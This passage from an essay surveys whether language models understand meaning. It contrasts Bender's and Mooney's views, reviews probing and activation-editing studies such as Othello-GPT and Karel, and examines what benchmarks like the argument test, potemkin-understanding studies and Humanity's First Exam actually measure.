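| −1 | 2% | 1% |
| −2 | 1% | 0% |

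Mooney's "never" is slightly too strong, because 1 percent of the ratings for people's answers were −1. More importantly, GPT-3 rarely gave really bad answers. Only 3 percent of its ratings were in the bottom two rows, and most of its weak answers were rated neutral.

Mooney also called the model "superhuman" when it was right, which is hard to accept after reading the answers. In one story, Matt and Sarah are pregnant and announce it to their friends on a cake. Asked why they were pregnant, one person wrote that they "had previously been intimate together", and GPT-3 wrote that they wanted to have a baby. Raters gave the person's answer +1 and GPT-3's +2, though the person's was just as true, if less helpful. Balasubramanian, Mooney and colleagues describe the results better in slides about the study, where they say that the models often gave "more convincing answers" and that people were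 more consistent.

In another story, Maggie leaves a cup of green juice out for a while and it starts to taste odd. When asked why she left the cup, GPT-3 answered that it was too heavy, and the raters scored this answer −2. The answer is grammatical and relevant, and people do leave heavy things behind, but hardly anyone would consider a cup of juice too heavy.

### Equal averages

An average can hide this kind of difference completely. Here are some invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, for ten answers by people and ten by a model:

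| | Ratings | Average | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 10 of 10 |
| Model | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 7 of 10 |

Someone who wants one brilliant answer and can recognise it should choose the model, but the people are the better choice when someone has to rely on every answer. If each answer independently has a 70 percent chance of being good, the chance that five in a row are good is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

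The real differences were smaller, but they compound in the same way. The overall averages were close, at 1.35 and 1.32, but when Lal and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its average rating was at least 1, people got 99 percent right and GPT-3 got 87 percent. If we again assume that the answers are independent, people would get five questions in a row right about 95 percent of the time, and GPT-3 about half the time.

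A program's accuracy can vary less than people's. Mooney's football program had the same average accuracy in English as the human commentators, but its scores ranged from 3.74 to 4.38 across matches, while theirs ranged from 3.59 to 4.58.

Lal and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's uneven results were in line with Bender and Koller's expectation that large models would stay on topic but sometimes fail to make sense. The results do fit that expectation, but they are much weaker evidence that form cannot teach meaning, because more text improved GPT-3's answers. Asked why Matt and Sarah wrote on the cake, GPT-3 first answered, "They wrote it on a cake." Given an extra sentence, it answered that they wanted to let their friends know they were expecting a baby. If it had failed the first time only because it had never seen a cake or a baby, the extra sentence should not have helped.

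These figures are also for GPT-3, which came out in 2020, so they can't show how often current models give very bad answers. Later tests of consistency are better evidence about that.

### Mooney and Bender compared

Mooney kept looking for the models' weak points after the interview. According to UT Austin's *Publications* page, he co-wrote a test in 2024 of how well models understand which steps in a plan depend on which others. In 2026 he published a test of the limitations of models that work with both images and text, and a study of how false text affects such models. So he does not seem to think that adding images alone solves the problem.

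In October 2026 Mooney took part in a panel on new directions for language research at a conference in Budapest. Hovy (2026) wrote about the event afterwards in *Thoughts On the State of NLP*, but covered only his own main points, so his account doesn't show what Mooney thinks.

Bender and Mooney agree more than their reputations might suggest. Both think words need a connection to something beyond other words, and both object to corporate secrecy. Bender wants to see the training data before she accepts claims about understanding. Mooney jokes that OpenAI should be called "closed AI" because outside researchers cannot examine its models. Asked in 2024 about the harm these systems could do, he said misinformation was his main near-term concern. Bender and her colleagues had warned about synthetic propaganda in 2021.

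Bender and Mooney disagree most about where the technology is going. Bender told Quanta that the shift towards using chatbots to do everything was "a dead end". Mooney told Green that the field had made constant progress through every change of method, and that he expected the next generation of models to be even better.

| Question | Bender | Mooney |
|---|---|---|
| What do words need a link to? | What people intend to communicate | Mainly perception and action |
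| Are language models intelligent? | She rejects the description | Yes, to a degree, but less than people |
| Do text-only models understand? | No, they have access only to form | They lack people's deep understanding of a text |
| Would a better design help? | Not if it still learns only from form | Yes, it could reduce the mistakes |
| Would images help? | They may allow an "extremely thin" kind of understanding | Yes, he sees this as a promising direction |

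## Do models build representations of what words are about?

Bender's argument starts from the input to a text-only model, and Mooney's studies of why-questions measured the quality of the output. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, because they can record and change the numbers that make it up. This lets them test the 2021 parrots paper's claim that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world".

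### Reading and changing a model's internal state

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find out whether activations carry certain information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, researchers record them for many words whose labels they already know. They train a probe to predict the labels from some of these activations and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each possible label by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results. It then picks the label with the highest score.

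A high score can be misleading because the probe is also trained. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained on lists of moves in a board game. Suppose its activations record the moves but not the position on the board. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training, work out the position from the moves and score almost perfectly.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be number 17 and "ran" always number 3. The model could not contain these labels, because the researchers had made them up, so a probe could do well only by memorising them. They compared two kinds of probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

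| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe memorises arbitrary labels so well that its score of 97.3 percent is poor evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, still describes the same comparison. Researchers also often check how much better a probe does on the trained network than on one with random parameters.

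Even a probe that passes these checks may have found information that the model never uses. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use that information to hold a pencil. So researchers also change the activations and see what happens to the output. In a simplified example from Goldstein and Levinstein, one activation is 1 when a square has a black disc, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it has a white disc. A researcher gives the model a game in which the square has a black disc, changes the 1 to −1 and lets the model continue. If the model now predicts moves that would be legal with a white disc there, it was using that number to keep track of the square.

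This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the information affects the output, while a probe shows only a correlation. It is also rarer. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that such experiments require access to a model's parameters, which limits most of them to small models and narrow tasks.

### The Othello board

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2023, and the models in them were small or are now long out of date. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of many other discs, which may have changed several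 times.

Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about the board, the colours, the rules or even that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

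A probe with a hidden layer could then read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained copy. The researchers also edited the activations to change one square in each of 1,000 positions. They counted as errors the legal moves the model missed and the illegal moves it predicted, judging both by the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered position could never arise in a legal game, so no training game could have contained the answer. Errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

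Linear probes had done badly, with error rates above 20 percent, so the more complex probe might have been doing much of the work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier team had been looking for the wrong labels. The model tracked which discs belonged to the player whose turn it was, not which were black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. A simple addition was then enough to change a square:

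x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction the probe associates with "mine", and α sets the size of the push. Pushing the activations this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The model's representation of the board does not fully explain how it finds legal moves, though. In the second half of a game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the full board did. Nanda and colleagues suspect the model has a shortcut for crowded boards.

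Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game Othello. They report that all seven recovered the board layout, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

If a game board counts as a world, Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT has a model of its world and uses it to produce its output. That contradicts the parrots paper's description as most people would read it. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the list of moves completely determines the position. Sentences about Canberra don't determine much about the city, and some of them are false.

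### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested something closer to Bender and Koller's Java example. Their programs control a robot, Karel, that can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker on an 8×8 grid. Each of the 500,000 training texts gave five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and then the program of 6 to 10 commands that turned each starting grid into its result. The texts never showed the grid partway through a program.

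After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks. Jin and Rinard trained probes on its activations after each command to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their most powerful probe averaged 82.3 percent accuracy.

That probe might have computed this from a record of the commands. So Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings, in which "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They then trained new probes on the same activations to read where the robot would have been under these meanings. If the activations contained only a list of commands, the probes should have done equally well with both sets of meanings. Instead, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 76.1 percent for the most powerful probe, and from 79.1 to 66.7 percent for a simpler one.

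The results suggest that the model represented what the robot was doing, but the probe still reached 76 percent with invented meanings, so it was clearly working out much of the answer itself. Jin and Rinard call this test an intervention, but they changed what the probe had to predict, not the model's activations. The test therefore does not show that the model used the robot's position to choose the next command, whereas the Othello edits did show that the model used the state of the board to choose its moves.

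They also suggest that the model has "a notion of intent", because a probe could extract some information about the robot's future positions before the model had written the commands. Two commands ahead, their best probe scored 77.3 percent, while guessing that nothing would change scored 75.6 percent. One command ahead, the guess scored higher than the probe, 83.9 percent to 79.2 percent. The guess had an advantage because it started from the robot's true state, but these results are still weak evidence of intent.

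The experiment counts most clearly against Bender and Koller's view that only a specially equipped learner could get meaning from unit tests, because nobody equipped this model to interpret the grids. It does not meet their original Java challenge, which had no inputs or outputs.

### Colours and directions

Othello and Karel are artificial languages, but other researchers looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared colour words in BERT and two similar models with human colour vision. They used 330 colour chips, the names people gave them, and a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the arrangement of the colour words inside the models matched the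 arrangement of the colours, although the models had never been shown any colours.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) suggests that this could happen because words for similar colours, such as "red" and "orange", may appear together more often than words for dissimilar ones, such as "red" and "green". The text would then reflect which colours are similar, as Julian Michael assumed in his story of the octopus that works out the colour words before it visits land.

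Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran a similar test on GPT-3. They gave it a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. For instance, [255, 165, 0] is orange. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and GPT-3 then had to name the colours for codes from another part.

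GPT-3 might have memorised the colour codes from web pages. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a new code but the relations between the colours stayed the same. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the right name was among GPT-3's top three answers 36 percent of the time, whether or not the colours were rotated. A memorised list of codes could not explain its accuracy on the rotated colours, though its top three answers still left out the right name most of the time.

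They did the same with direction words in a small grid written out as text. Suppose the examples show that "north" now means right. A model that represents how the four directions relate should work out that "east" means down. GPT-3 could handle rotated worlds like this, but smaller models could not. GPT-3 failed when the researchers scrambled the directions so that no consistent relation remained, which suggests that it had been relying on those relations.

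These tests used only GPT-3's answers, so they are less direct evidence about its internal state than the Othello edits are. An RGB code is also a string of digits, so a sceptic could say that GPT-3 had just connected words to more text. Patel and Pavlick conclude only that models trained on text alone may learn enough structure to be grounded later with little data. That fits Bender's remark that a learner with a toehold could get a long way.

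*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a similar result for pictures. Researchers have found fairly simple mathematical mappings between the vectors in language models and those in computer vision models, and the two seem to become more alike as the models grow. If the two sets of vectors are already arranged similarly, a few labelled photographs might be enough to supply the connection missing from Bender and Koller's example of the jumping dogs.

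### Good directions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

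Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. The first model learned from the shortest routes between two points, the second from routes where the researchers had varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks. The models seemed to perform very well. For example, 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

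The researchers then tested whether these abilities came from a coherent map. If two different routes lead to the same corner, and the destination is the same, then the same directions should be possible from there. They also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe reads the current corner correctly | Same continuations allowed from the same corner | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
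|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

(The figures are rounded, and every model made a few illegal turns.)

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan's. So the model had not simply learned the right map and made occasional errors.

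These results show a weakness in probing. A probe could read the current corner almost perfectly from a model whose map was still incoherent, because a model can locate each corner without connecting them correctly.

Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li's Othello models in the same way. The one trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did not, and it failed at once when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. Random games reach all kinds of positions, while good players keep to a small part of the possible game. Human writing is more like the championship games, since people write about what they find worth mentioning.

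That is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. The random-walk model was trained on 91 million routes all over Manhattan but still treated different routes to the same corner differently half the time.

### Planets without gravity

Some of Bender's critics compare learning from text to discovering the laws behind the planets' movements, and Guerzhoy hopes that a preference for simple theories would lead the learner to the right one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a model on simulated planets.

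They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

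F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three did not include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search found Newton's law.

The test is somewhat harsh. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contain little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. Kepler also predicted orbits well without knowing the law of gravity, and it would be odd to say he understood nothing about planets. But neither point explains why the formulas changed from one sample to the next. In this case, accurate prediction did not lead the model to the simple theory Guerzhoy hoped for.

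Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained an Othello model to output the whole board. Even when it got the board wrong, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that such a model often recovers only "enough of" the board to predict what comes next.

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "world model" from a strong one. A language model has a world model in the weak sense if a probe can read the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, affect the output and carry over to new situations. They think language models mostly have world models in the weak sense, and compare what models learn from human writing to a collection of partly inconsistent sketches.

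### Inside larger models

Similar evidence about models that people use is harder to find. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical events, from the activations of Llama-2. So a model trained on text can contain information about where places are. The study's results came from probes, which do not by themselves show that the model uses the coordinates when it answers a question about a city.

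Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic got further in 2025 with a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it wrote rhyming couplets and found that patterns for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed or replaced the planned word, the second line changed. This is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly stitching together" words, because the model had prepared the end of the second line before it wrote the beginning. But rhyme concerns the sound of words, which is a matter of form, so the experiment is better evidence that the model plans than that it represents meaning.

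Another 2024 study, by Zhu and colleagues, bears on the parrots paper's claim that language models have no model of the reader's mind. The researchers gave two small models stories like the one about Maxi, whose chocolate someone moves while he is out of the room. Probes could read what the character believed separately from what was true. Changing the activations along the directions the probes used changed the models' answers, even on tasks the researchers had not trained the probes on. Maxi is not the reader, but the result shows that a model can represent somebody's false belief and use it. Bortoletto and colleagues found that these representations were brittle, because prompt changes that should have made no difference affected them.

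Language models also seem to do arithmetic piecemeal. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues showed in 2025 that models add numbers with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each handle a narrow pattern. A model that gets sums right this way may not have learned the general procedure that children learn at school.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial knowledge in several languages by having models rotate a layout described in words. GPT-4o succeeded 1.9 percent of the time in English and 26.9 percent in Korean, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash never succeeded in English. These low scores may not measure spatial knowledge very well. On a related rotation check, a very small model scored 100 percent in Arabic and zero in English, which looks more like repeating one answer than understanding space. None of these models is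 among today's strongest.

Outside researchers usually cannot repeat experiments on the internal state of the newest commercial models, because only the developers have the parameters. Running code and using tools should give a model some grounding, but van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether this changes its internal representations.

### Meaning, or structure that people interpret?

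Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They compare the experiments with the conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. An internal state should carry information about a thing and help cause the system's behaviour. Some theories also require that its structure mirror the thing's structure, or that it arose through a process of selection. Othello-GPT's representation of the board satisfies the first two conditions, the colour words are evidence for the third, and Goldstein and Levinstein count training as a process of selection.

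Lyre considers world models the best argument that language models have an elementary kind of understanding. He also thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptics, because we normally explain meaningful behaviour by supposing that a system has internal states with content. Anyone who accepts the behaviour but denies the content should explain how the behaviour is possible without it. The results fit Piantadosi and Hill's view even more easily, because they think a concept gets its meaning from the relations between internal states.

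A more sceptical reading of the same experiments is that the rules of Othello put a certain structure into the lists of moves, training reproduced that structure inside the model, and people who had seen an Othello board recognised it. Nothing inside the model connects the structure to wooden discs. It would equally fit a game with the same rules played with coins, or one never played on a board. Bender and Koller's "reflection" of meaning and Salvaggio's closed world would both be fair descriptions of what Othello-GPT has learned.

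The experiments with edited activations limit how much of the internal board could come from people's interpretation. Editing the activations changed which moves the model predicted, and a researcher's choice of labels cannot do that, so the board affects the model's predictions whatever anyone calls it. Li and colleagues also started with the wrong labels, and the model turned out to track the discs differently than they had expected, which shows that people can misread a structure they did not invent.

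The sceptical reading is more convincing about reference. Even a perfect internal board would not pick out one particular set of discs in the world, and the theories of reference discussed earlier disagree about what else a word needs in order to refer. Editing activations cannot settle that question, but it could show how coherent a model's knowledge is. Researchers could change a model's representation of where Canberra is, then ask it how far Canberra is from Sydney and how long the drive takes. If both answers changed to match the new location, the model would be using something like a single map. If only the distance changed, its knowledge would be closer to the inconsistent sketches that van Duijn and colleagues describe.

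## Do current models pass tests of understanding, and what do the tests measure?

Researchers who can't look inside a model have to judge it by its answers, but a model may answer correctly without using the ability the test is meant to measure. This happened with BERT in 2019, and researchers worked out how it got the right answers.

### How BERT nearly passed a test of argument

Arguments usually leave something out. Someone who says "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" is assuming that it is bad to get wet. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, use a similar example to explain a test in which a program reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two assumptions connects them. The wrong assumption would support the opposite claim. If it were good to get wet, rain would be a reason to leave the umbrella at home. Here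 is one item from the test, slightly reworded:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google |
| Right assumption | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Wrong assumption | All other search engines redirect to Google |

To answer this by reasoning, a program would need to know that Google is a search engine and how choice relates to monopoly. In an earlier competition, all but one of the programs had scored 60 percent or less, and guessing would score 50. BERT's best run reached 77 percent. People with no training in the task averaged 80 percent, and those with training averaged 91.

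Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge, so they looked at the items it tended to get right. Certain words in the assumptions seemed to help, especially "not". In 64 percent of the items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was the right one 61 percent of the time. Someone who picked it in those items and guessed in the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57 percent. That isn't much better than guessing on every item, but there were many such cues, and BERT was good at combining them.

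They then removed the claim and the reason, and trained and tested BERT on the pairs of assumptions alone. This left no argument to complete, but BERT still got up to 71 percent right. Putting back the reason added four points and putting back the claim added two, which makes up the full 77. Niven and Kao concluded that cues explained BERT's entire score. The sum is rough because it uses the best runs of a model whose results varied a lot.

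Their other experiment is more convincing. They added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't pick the right one from its wording alone. On this version, BERT averaged 50 percent, and its best run reached 53.

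The test's designers had nearly discovered the problem themselves. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), they added reversed arguments to the training data, and their programs then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task "by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". But the published test still contained cues that BERT could use.

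Niven and Kao wrote that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for this version of BERT, which had learned the task from 1,210 examples full of cues, but it is weak evidence about later models. Some later tests include a check like theirs. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, researchers looked at each question without its picture and dropped or rewrote any they could answer from the wording or common knowledge.

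### What a test is supposed to measure

A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. The argument test turned out to have very little construct validity for BERT. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that benchmarks of "general" ability have a deeper problem, which removing cues cannot fix. The paper's central image is the story of Grover's museum, which Bender also told in her debate with Bubeck. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and nobody seems to have planned which rooms to include.

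Raji and colleagues think the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) came about in much the same way. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. The final tasks all involved classifying English sentences or pairs of sentences. None covered how context changes what a speaker means. People took a high score to show much more than skill at these tasks. When Microsoft's DeBERTa beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

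GLUE also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a wrong answer did not show which of the two a program lacked. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) separates knowing facts about a language from being able to read it. It covers facts about a language that Kenyan schools teach to young children, but its questions are in English. If they were in the language itself, a model might know the fact and still answer incorrectly because it had misread the question.

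Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they recommend tests of specific, practical tasks, along with methods such as Niven and Kao's for finding out how a program fails. They say that adding more tasks can't make a benchmark general. This is a good argument against a name like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", but it is less persuasive as an argument that a limited set of questions can't be evidence of a broader ability. An examiner who watches someone drive on a few streets learns quite a lot about how they will drive elsewhere. Sugawara and Tsugita take the more moderate view that a test provides inductive evidence of understanding but cannot define it.

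### Right definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why a short exam can work for people and fail for models. People misunderstand things in relatively few ways, and consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with a question or two.

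They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function, f, that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people have. A set of questions, S, is a "keystone" if only someone with the correct interpretation could get all of them right:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

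A language model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, in which case it could agree with f* on every exam question and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to follow it when asked to write in it, and then recognises that its words do not rhyme.

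To find out how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to use them:

| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an example | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | about 28% |
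| Produce an example | Construct a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | Complete a partly hidden haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

(The rate in the first row is double the share of wrong answers, so that 1 stands for guessing.)

The models also contradicted themselves. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked which it was, the two answers disagreed about 32 percent of the time. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, the figure was under 2 percent. But in another test, where models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, about a third of o3-mini's grades did not fit the answers. In one case Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong.

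Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but most teachers have met students who can't. The paper gives examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but it has no human scores on the same questions, so it can't show how much larger the gap between defining and using a concept is for models. Some of the questions were also matters of judgement. For psychological biases, the models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a behavioural scientist decided the right answers.

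The researchers considered the objection that a definition alone is too easy a keystone, so they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it got ten more right. This improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, and a model that was right 90 percent of the time would meet it only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Even with these reservations, the results fit Mooney's view that the models are smart and stupid in surprising combinations. They also make Bender's doubts about benchmarks more precise, since a test valid for people may not be valid for models. They do not show whether a model can learn meaning from form.

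The seven models are now well behind the best ones. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), the gap between knowing something and using it is much smaller. On four middle-school physical science topics, models got about 97 percent of the recall questions right, and about 91 percent of both the conceptual and the applied questions. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and school science is probably easier than game theory. But in this subject at least, models that know the facts can nearly always apply them.

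### Changing the rules and changing the wording

Niven and Kao's reversed claims changed the right answer but kept most of the words. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of social intelligence for household robots, did something similar with much newer models. In one part, the model receives the rules of a particular home, such as a rule that guests keep their shoes on. A model that ignored the rule and went by what most households do might pass, but it would then fail when the researchers reversed the rule. Models passed with the original rules in 57 cases, and in 56 of those they also passed with the reversed rules.

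This contrasts sharply with BERT and is good evidence that the models used the rules they were given. It supports the view that the weaknesses of earlier models are disappearing. But the figure covers only cases a model had passed at first, so it does not show how often the models failed.

Other tests keep the meaning the same and change the wording. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared people and models on survey questions. When the researchers paraphrased questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time. A model called Scout did so about 90 percent of the time, and eight other models always did.

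The models were more consistent than people, but that does not mean they understood the questions better, since a program that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent. Scout gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 93 percent of the time, but gave contradictory answers to about 21 percent of the items that described opposite traits.

The order of the options can also matter. Reversing the options for a question about how much attention people pay to politics lowered the share of people who chose one of the options by about 4.4 percentage points. That option's share fell by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and changed by half a point or less for three other models. A change in a model's answer when the wording changes counts against its understanding only if people's answers don't change in the same way.

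### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested variation and repetition together. Their exam has 544 questions that most people should find easy. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it is shown a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

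The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, which makes sixteen right answers. The five best of the 18 models scored as follows:

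| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when a model needs to succeed only once in four tries | 100% |
| Families answered correctly every time | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Some of the smaller models did far worse on the last measure, and the lowest score in Kelly and colleagues' main chart is 18.6 percent. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

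To see why the measures differ so much, suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent.

- Its chance of being right at least once in four tries is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.
- Its chance of being right sixteen times in a row is p¹⁶.

With p = 0.97, the first is more than 99.99 percent and the second is only 61 percent. A test that gives credit for one success in four tries therefore can't distinguish an excellent model from one that regularly makes mistakes.

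The five best models passed 86 percent of the families, more than the 61 percent expected if their mistakes were independent, so the mistakes were clustered in certain families. If such a model gets 3 percent of all answers wrong, and all its mistakes fall in the 14 percent of families it fails, then it gets about 21 percent of the answers in those families wrong (0.03 ÷ 0.14) and every answer in the other families right.

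This is close to the unevenness Mooney saw in GPT-3's answers to why-questions, though current models are far more accurate. The 100 percent in the table shows that the best models could solve all of these tasks, though they did not do so every time. This inconsistency is awkward for users because the questions a model gets wrong don't look any harder than the others.

### Trouble with pictures

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Of the 544 questions, 316 (58 percent) included pictures, so a question with a picture was at least twice as likely to produce a mistake as one without. Letting a model reason for longer before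 answering helped much less with pictures than with text.

Someone who miscounts the mugs in a photograph still knows what a mug is. By Bender and Koller's definition, a model that answers "five" when the correct answer is four has probably understood the question, because it worked out what the person wanted to know. So most mistakes in this exam are poor evidence that models don't understand language. They matter more on Mooney's view, because a model that often misjudges where things are has only a weak connection to the world through perception.

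### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. The question also needed "shock value", meaning that a mistake would look absurd in such a capable model. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but the scores do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Rojas writes that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong. The true figure for everyday easy questions must be lower, because the exam leaves out questions that all five models always got right.

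Other tests have the same bias. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions, and its organisers rejected any that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The low scores when the test came out in early 2025 were therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen. *HumanSightBench* also removed questions that were too easy for models, and acknowledges that it does not specify which models were used for this.

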